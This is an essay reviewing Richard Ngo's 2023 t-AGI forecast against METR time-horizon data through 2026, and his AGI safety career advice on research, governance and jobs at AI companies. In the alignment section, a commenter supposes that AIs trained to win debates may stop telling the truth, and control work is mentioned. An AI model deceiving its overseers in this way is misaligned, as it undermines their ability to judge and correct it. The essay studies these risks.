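In the comments in May 2023, Daniel Kokotajlo asked Ngo how long it would be before an AI agent could work towards goals for several days as coherently as a typical professional. Ngo guessed that t was then one second and would grow tenfold every year and a half. He counted a day as 10,000 seconds, so he expected coherence over several days in six or seven years, in 2029 or 2030. He called the growth rate a very rough ballpark and said that closer study could persuade him to halve or double it.

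METR reports doubling times, so Ngo's guess of a tenfold increase every 18 months needs converting. A doubling takes log₁₀ 2, or about 0.301, of the time a tenfold increase takes, which is about 5.4 months. His allowance for error gives a range of 2.7 to 10.8 months.

| Estimate | Time to double | Time to grow tenfold |
|---|---|---|
| Ngo's guess, May 2023 | 5.4 months | 18 months |
| Kwa and colleagues, models from 2019 to 2025 | 6.8 months | 23 months |
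| METR, January 2026, models since 2023 | 4.3 months | 14 months |
| METR, January 2026, models since 2024 | 2.9 months | 10 months |
| METR's update of November 2026, as reported | 3.6 months | 12 months |

The January figures come from a revision in which METR expanded its suite to 228 tasks and doubled the number that take eight hours or more. Before the revision, METR estimated a doubling time of 165 days for models since 2023, almost exactly Ngo's guess. The new tasks lowered the estimated horizons of older models and raised those of recent ones, which cut the doubling time to 131 days.

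The latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), came out on 20 November. The Information reported in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) that models such as GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that time horizons are doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

So Ngo's growth rate was a little slow, but every estimate in the table falls within the range he allowed. His levels were much further off, if METR's horizon is the test. At his rate, one second in spring 2023 becomes about three and a half minutes by autumn 2026, but the reported horizon is around 40 hours. Most of this gap comes from the starting point, since METR's revised horizon for the original GPT-4 is 3.5 minutes, about 200 times Ngo's one second. Had he started there, his rate would have given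 about 12 hours by autumn 2026, roughly a third of the reported figure. The 200-fold difference also roughly indicates how far apart the two measures can be for a single system. GPT-4 could do many short software tasks with clear answers long before it could beat most experts at most kinds of thinking.

For the same reason, a week-long horizon doesn't refute Ngo's date of 2029 or 2030. Kokotajlo had asked about a wide range of tasks, and models still do worse where success depends on judgment. METR's update included such tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which cites MIT Technology Review. Models had to design new tests of AI, and METR's staff judged none of the designs useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

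Data from inside AI companies support the same conclusion. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared extrapolations of METR's chart with the horizons that OpenAI and Google report for their internal work. At 80% success, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. A factor of 33 is about five doublings, or 18 months of progress at the current rate. But Naam found that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than the extrapolations predicted, so the gap between the chart and real work may be widening.

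Kokotajlo had expected growth to start slowly and then accelerate. He thought an AI that had become really good at 2,000-second tasks (about 33 minutes) would soon generalise to much longer ones, and that it would automate much of AI research, making each further step faster. His median projection had AI reaching 2,000 seconds in 2026 and 10,000 seconds less than a year later.

Growth did speed up. *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (ryan_greenblatt, 2025) put the doubling time at about 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. It is less clear that growth has kept accelerating, as Kokotajlo's view requires. METR's January estimate for models since 2024 was 89 days, and the reported figure for November is about 110. The two estimates use different tasks, so the apparent slowdown may not be real, but they look more like a single shift to a faster exponential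 than continuing acceleration. Ngo could account for that by changing his year and a half to a year.

The shift also has a simpler explanation than AI speeding up AI research. Developers were spending far more on reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and training rewards its successes. This method works best where a computer can check the answer. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found acceleration mainly in programming and mathematics, where such checks are easy, and cautioned that other abilities might not have sped up as much. *METR Time Horizons*, an analysis of the January revision, predicted that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizable share of computing budgets. Growth had not slowed by November.

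Still, the feedback Kokotajlo described now seems to exist. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that the company was making progress about twice as fast as before, and attributed perhaps 80% of the speed-up to AI. Outsiders can't check this well, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR also thought much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations.

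The feedback came at a longer time horizon on METR's scale than Kokotajlo's numbers imply. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's horizon was about an hour in early 2025, well past 2,000 seconds, and that August ryan_greenblatt judged that progress was only somewhat faster than its historical rate. But Kokotajlo's 2,000 seconds referred to an AI that could do pretty much all relevant intellectual tasks of that length, which is far more demanding than succeeding at half of METR's software tasks of that length.

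METR's assessment changed Kokotajlo's forecast. According to *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), he and his co-authors now expect AI that can replace a company's human researchers to arrive in 2027. Kokotajlo had previously given it a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. The new date is close to his 2023 projection, in which runaway progress began the year after AI reached 2,000 seconds.

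In 2023 Kokotajlo admitted that his view and Ngo's would hardly diverge until it was "pretty much too late". Ngo could project the measured growth of t forward at the same rate for years, while Kokotajlo would use that growth to estimate how long remained before AI research took off. The evidence so far favours Ngo on the rate and Kokotajlo on the mechanism, but the next year or two should provide a much better test.

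### Equal multiples are not equal steps

Forecasts like "tenfold every year and a half" are easiest to interpret if each tenfold increase is about equally hard. METR's formula similarly assumes that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, tested this assumption on METR's data on 228 tasks and 26 AI models. They replaced the formula's straight line with a curve, shared by all the models, that could rise quickly in some places and slowly in others.

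They found that difficulty for AI barely increases as the time a task takes humans goes from 2 to 30 minutes, though it rises fairly steadily outside that range. A model that can do three-minute tasks is therefore close to doing thirty-minute ones. Going from 30 minutes to 5 hours is also a tenfold increase, but a much harder one. Their curve also predicted held-out results better than METR's formula did, which suggests that the flat stretch is not an accident of the method.

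Models crossed this flat stretch between GPT-4, with a time horizon of about 4 minutes in 2023, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with about an hour in early 2025. About three of those roughly four doublings took little extra ability, so growth in those two years looks more impressive than it was. The flat stretch can't explain the speed since then, because all of the later growth was above 30 minutes. Going from an hour in early 2025 to a working week in autumn 2026 also means a doubling about every three and a half months.

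The finding is also a problem for one of Kokotajlo's arguments. He expected abilities to generalise quickly to longer tasks once AI had mastered 2,000-second ones, but difficulty starts rising again after the flat stretch at almost exactly 2,000 seconds.

Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute that measured horizons have grown exponentially, but that growth is hard to interpret. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that no measure of AI ability has equal steps, as the Celsius scale does for temperature, so claims that AI is "improving exponentially" or "hitting the wall" depend on the scale chosen. Time has an advantage over most scales because an employer can understand what a week of work is, even if extending AI's horizon from one week to two is harder than reaching the first week.

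The longest horizons also rest on little human data. In January, METR had measured human times for only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more and estimated the rest. ErnestScribbler tested how much errors in the human times matter and found that doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation. The horizons themselves could shift by a factor of 2.3 in either direction if the timings were systematically off by as much as one person typically differs from another. This supports Kwa and colleagues' decision to trust the trend more than individual numbers. However, ErnestScribbler could not rule out that METR gave its harder tasks to stronger people, which would bias the trend too.

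### Other uses of t-AGI

METR's measurement is the most influential use of Ngo's idea, but other writers took it up earlier. Lukas Finnveden, a researcher on AI risk, linked to *Clarifying and predicting AGI* in two posts of 26 May 2023: *Before smart AI, there will be many mediocre or specialized AIs* and *Some thoughts on automating alignment research*. Teaching texts followed in March 2024, including an AI Safety 101 chapter on human-level AI and the strategy curriculum of MATS, a training programme for safety researchers. In January 2025 the question-and-answer site AISafety.info linked to the post in its entry on how AGI, transformative AI and superintelligence differ.

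## The career advice: research, governance and what was disputed

Ngo wrote *AGI safety career advice* because people kept asking him the same questions. He assumed readers already agreed that AGI safety is the most valuable thing to work on. He first discussed general attitude, then alignment research and governance.

### Fit and initiative

Ngo's first advice was to choose work by personal fit, meaning a combination of what you are really good at and enjoy. He thought the gap between a great fit and a mediocre one outweighs the other differences in impact between most pairs of AGI safety jobs. 80,000 Hours similarly argued in its guide to technical safety careers that fit probably matters more than the years one might lose to a PhD. Neither offered data, and the advice is hard to follow at the start of a career, when people don't yet know what they are good at.

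Ngo's solution was for newcomers to get fast feedback by trying a small, concrete project, instead of only reading, and seeing how quickly they made progress. He wrote that after a lot of experience, people may start to wonder why everyone else is doing so badly at something they themselves find obvious. A few top researchers who read his draft had never felt this, but one interpretability researcher commented that the feeling had been one of the clearest signs of getting good at the work, because there were so many easy discoveries that nobody was making.

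He also argued that much remains undone simply because nobody has got around to it. One friend had worked at four top alignment organisations, each time in a job that did not exist until she suggested it. He made an exception for outreach and political advocacy, because alignment has far more supporters than researchers and he worried that overconfident advocates with little technical knowledge would dominate the discussion.

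### Alignment research

Ngo thought good mentors were the scarcest resource in alignment research. He advised beginners to find the best mentor they could, even outside the field, since most of the best researchers were not working on alignment. But a PhD takes years and AGI might come soon, so the mentor should be excited about supervising something relevant to alignment. The shortage of mentors is easy to believe, because 80,000 Hours estimated at the time that only around 300 people were doing technical work on existential risks from AI.

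Ngo told beginners to work directly with neural networks. He wrote that first-year undergraduate mathematics is enough to start and that coding skill matters much more. Beginners could learn by implementing algorithms and replicating papers, then try to improve on the results. He advised junior researchers to assume that conceptual work is useless until it leads to code or proofs, and that they will have to produce those themselves. He expected many people from the rationalist community around LessWrong to disagree, and thought they greatly overestimated conceptual work.

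He named three main research directions:

- **Scalable oversight** uses powerful models to help people judge AI behaviour, so that training rewards the right things. In debate, the version he recommended most often, two AIs argue opposite sides in front of a human judge.
- **Mechanistic interpretability** is the study of how neural networks work internally, for example which algorithm a network has learned for a particular task.
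- **Alignment theory** is the search for mathematical frameworks for reasoning about advanced AI. Ngo wasn't optimistic about any existing approach, but thought that even a partial success could be a big deal.

Ngo considered three other areas important but less central. Evaluations, such as METR's, measure how dangerous or misaligned a model is. In unrestricted adversarial training, researchers look for inputs that would make a misaligned system misbehave. Threat modelling means working out how AGI could lead to catastrophe.

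Ngo took seriously the worry that scalable oversight would just make AI more capable. A model can often recognise a good answer that it could not have written, and teaching it to write such answers makes it more capable. But a model may also detect flaws that it cannot explain, and Ngo argued that teaching it to explain them in terms people understand is clearly an advance for alignment.

One commenter argued that debate leaves the hard part unsolved, because nothing guarantees that AIs trained to win will keep telling the truth as they become more capable. Ngo replied that a method only needs to align an AGI that can then align its successor: "We need to get to the moon, not to Andromeda." The commenter answered that nobody knows when the rocket will explode. This is a good answer because Ngo's plan depends on debate working for systems more capable than any researchers had tested.

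Ngo also listed three lines of work that he thought newcomers overrate. In cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, which Stuart Russell champions, an AI learns what a person wants while helping them. In his work on natural abstractions, John Wentworth explores whether different minds tend to arrive at the same concepts. The third line relies on AI systems that optimize only for immediate results. A reader objected that both critiques of natural abstractions Ngo had linked described the core idea as promising. The reader quoted a version of the post that claimed "compelling critiques" of the core intuitions behind these lines, but the post no longer contains that phrase.

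### Governance

For governance research, Ngo's main advice was to pick one topic and try to become an expert on it, by writing as well as reading. He thought a beginner could plausibly push forward the frontier within six months. He listed 24 topics that he thought lacked a world expert, in three clusters of eight:

- **Computing power:** how to track AI chips, detect data centres and verify what developers do with them. Most of these topics came from a paper by Yonadav Shavit.
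- **Security:** how to protect models from theft and tampering, and how to monitor large numbers of AI systems.
- **Institutions and society:** which US regulator could best oversee large training runs, where export controls on China have gaps, and how political debate about AI might polarise.

Six months seems optimistic for the security topics. One reader asked whether anyone could become a world expert on preventing model theft without first becoming an expert in general information security.

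Ngo thought people overrate analysis and underrate concrete proposals. He advised people not to worry too much about political feasibility, because options would open up as AI advanced.

Ngo gave quantitative models the lowest priority. He argued that even a very successful model might only move his credence in some claim from 25% to 75%, a factor of three, whereas one governance plan could be ten or a hundred times as effective as another. But models are valuable because they help people choose between plans, and this benefit can exceed a factor of three. Suppose plan A is worth 90 if the claim is true and nothing otherwise, while plan B is worth 31 if the claim is false and nothing otherwise. At 25% credence, A has an expected value of 22.5 and B has 23.25, so B is slightly better. At 75%, A has an expected value of 67.5 and B only 7.75, so switching to A is almost nine times as good as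 staying with B. If neither plan can do harm, this change in credence can improve the expected value by at most a factor of nine. That is close to the bottom of Ngo's range, so his ranking mostly holds.

The argument fails when a plan can backfire. If a plan is worth 100 when the claim is true and -50 when it is false, the same change in credence raises its expected value from -12.5 to 62.5. The model's result then determines whether the plan is worth attempting at all. Such cases may be common, since Ngo later agreed that much of AI safety consists of working out how not to do more harm than good. His other objection to models, that even a few adjustable parameters let people reproduce what they already believed, holds up better.

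Ngo thought that telling AI companies to care more about safety rarely worked. He recommended bringing them a specific request, the steps it would take and the name of someone who had agreed to lead the effort. This requires skill at getting things done in large organisations, which he thought most effective altruists lacked. (Effective altruism is a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good.) One reader worried that few people have both this skill and experience of coding AI models. Ngo replied that influencing companies depends more on organisational skill, while alignment research depends more on coding. He added that ability matters more than credentials.

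Ngo gave little advice on government jobs, which he said were outside his expertise. He suggested short master's degrees and policy fellowships as quick routes in, and thought even a small formal qualification in AI would help.

### Proposals or public support

Readers liked the post. One translated it into Spanish, and a moderator curated it on the EA Forum, which gives a post extra prominence. The main dispute was about what was holding governance back.

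Peter Park, one of the commenters, wanted Ngo to add public awareness as a category of work, because he thought governance ideas were stuck for lack of public support. Ngo replied that governance lacked good, concrete proposals, and that public support would grow by default as companies released more powerful systems. Park answered that this might happen too late, because a catastrophe could come before enough people were worried. Another commenter, Akash, called the disagreement a major crux in AI governance. He wanted more of both kinds of work but preferred awareness at the margin, partly because he thought it was neglected.

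Ngo thought Akash underestimated how concrete a proposal has to be. Advocates can demand that companies pass safety evaluations, but somebody also has to specify the evaluations. He pointed out that advances in AI had just created a lot of political will "for free", and that safety advocates had used it to push a deeply flawed proposal for a six-month pause.

Ngo seems to have been right about 2023. The Future of Life Institute organised the open letter calling for that pause, and its report *Policymaking in the Pause* made seven recommendations, including outside audits, national AI agencies and controls on access to computing power. But each would have needed much more detail before a legislature could vote on it.

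By late 2026 much of that detail existed. According to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), members of the US Congress had put forward three major proposals by early December. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would place government evaluators inside AI companies and let the government limit how fast capabilities grow. None of the three proposals is law.

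Detailed proposals are therefore not enough, and the evidence on political support is mixed. Alfour's *The Spectre haunting the “AI Safety” Community* (2026) reports that the campaign group ControlAI briefed more than 150 British lawmakers in just over a year. Of these, 112 supported its campaign on superintelligence, extinction risk and binding regulation, although some people had advised the group to stick to "current issues". This suggests that awareness work can win support that would not have come otherwise, but backing a campaign is a much smaller commitment for a politician than voting for a law. American politicians with more to lose were warier. MINT Research's *AI Buildout and Political Power* (2026) cites an August Axios article about Senator Bernie Sanders's push to pause AI, in which roughly half of the possible Democratic presidential candidates for 2028 did not respond.

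Some of the pressure is also about data centres, which face growing local opposition. Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez leads a House bill for a moratorium on them, according to MINT Research. A moratorium might slow AI down, but it would not help anyone decide which models are too dangerous to release. In April 2026 Ngo told the podcast Manifold that political will would keep building and that much would depend on its direction. He liked the idea of a pause if somebody could design a mechanism that was hard to corrupt, and wished people would spend more time working on one. In *The Flood*, Leicht describes Washington's AI safety groups as a handful of organisations with a narrow range of tactics, so few people are in a position to do this work.

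Park's worry about timing has held up best. Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would start 18 months after it passed, so even if Congress passed it immediately, they would begin in mid-2028. Kokotajlo and his co-authors now expect AI to be able to replace a company's human researchers before then.

### Whether to work at the leading companies

Ngo recommended internships at AI labs as one way to find a mentor. In the same month, Remmelt Ellen, an organiser in the AI safety community, complained to 80,000 Hours that its job board listed roles at OpenAI and Anthropic. Some, such as IT support and product engineering, had nothing to do with safety. Ellen argued that talented recruits help these companies grow, and that safety work makes them look responsible and helps them avoid stricter rules.

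80,000 Hours removed one listing but kept most of the others. It replied that it did not think technical safety research at these companies was harmful overall, and that even a job outside safety could be the best career step for some readers. It referred to a longer article that urged great care before joining a company that might do enormous harm. But part of Ellen's complaint was that people who click on a job advert may never see such an article, and 80,000 Hours did not address that point.

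Ngo resigned from OpenAI in November 2024. Transformer's *Yet another AI safety researcher has left OpenAI* reports that he told colleagues that unanswered questions about the previous year had made it harder to trust that his work there would benefit the world in the long term. He had also come to see that helping AGI go well was much harder than he had thought. Data Center Dynamics' *Richard Ngo quits OpenAI governance team over concerns about departure from mission* reports that he said there was no single main reason for leaving.

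Ngo has not published a new edition of the career advice, but he has reversed an important part of it. In 2023 he cited reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model using people's ratings of its answers, as alignment work that the industry had adopted very widely. In his 2026 post *What just happened?*, he describes RLHF as one of the ways alignment researchers sped up AI. Some of them also worked on WebGPT, a model that could browse the web, on the theory that looking things up would make models more honest. ChatGPT grew out of these projects, and its launch drew many billions of dollars into AI. Ngo concludes that "alignment research" is not robustly good for the world under any widely used definition.

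He complains that people who tend to achieve the opposite of their stated goals can't be trusted with great power, though he does not claim to know that speeding up AI was bad overall. Paul Christiano, who helped develop RLHF, thinks ChatGPT would have had a very similar effect without it. Ngo replies that people preferred the answers of a small OpenAI model trained with RLHF to those of a model over 100 times larger trained without it. This shows that RLHF made models much more pleasant to use, but it doesn't show how long somebody else would have taken to release a popular chatbot.

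Readers of the first post in the series, *What just happened*, raised the same difficulty. One suggested that capabilities had been easier to advance than alignment, in which case there may have been no better strategy. Another argued that Anthropic had done more good alignment work than whichever company would otherwise have taken its place. These objections don't show that a particular job at one of these companies is worth taking, but they weaken the case for refusing them all.

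Ngo now wants people to judge organisations by whether they will talk honestly about what went wrong, and to consider this when deciding where to work. He also fears that the rest of effective altruism will become mainly a recruiting pipeline for Anthropic, which he sees as a reason not to judge student groups by how many members they place in jobs.

### What has dated

Ngo no longer considers his three main research directions equally central. On the podcast he called mechanistic interpretability and agent foundations, a branch of alignment theory, the two most central. He thought scalable oversight was less principled, though perhaps more directly useful.

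The balance of work has also shifted since 2023, when Ngo wrote that researchers had published little about evaluations. *PSA almost nobody is working on alignment* (Nguyen and Barnett, June 2026) listed evaluations first among the indirect work that occupied much of the field, alongside policy and "control", which means limiting the damage that a misaligned AI could do. Ngo now sees much evaluation work as a way to persuade policymakers and company leaders to act. That fits his 2023 view that the main purpose of evaluations is to help people make decisions and coordinate.

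One commenter in 2023 thought the post paid too little attention to how groups, institutions and societies should change as AI spreads. Ngo has since moved in that direction. *Third-wave AI safety needs sociopolitical thinking* (Ngo, 2025) addresses the politics of AI safety, and he now studies intelligent agents as collections of smaller agents that cooperate and compete, partly using ideas from sociology.

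This work is highly conceptual, and he told the podcast that academic papers leave little room for vague ideas that become precise only gradually. This is in some tension with his advice to beginners, though he had allowed that senior researchers might work this way after years of hands-on experience. His emphasis on coding skill may be more out of date, now that AI agents can do software tasks that take people days. Beginners still need to understand experiments well enough to notice when an agent has got one wrong.

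Anecdotal evidence on hiring suggests that experienced people are still scarce. Marais quotes a 2026 account by a generalist who had moved into AI safety and thought the field was constrained mainly by talent, not funding. The generalist wanted more effort to recruit experienced people who could start and lead organisations, and thought most existing fellowships served as internship programmes for AI companies. Ngo agrees that a lack of talent is a far bigger obstacle than a lack of money, and adds that funders struggle to recognise good research even in hindsight.

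If so, a good mentor is at least as valuable to a beginner as in 2023, but probably no easier to find. One of Ngo's readers, about to finish a PhD in applied machine learning, asked how to get a full-time job when alignment employers were either tiny or extremely selective. Ngo's friend got her jobs by proposing them herself, but that is much easier for someone whose work the organisation already knows.
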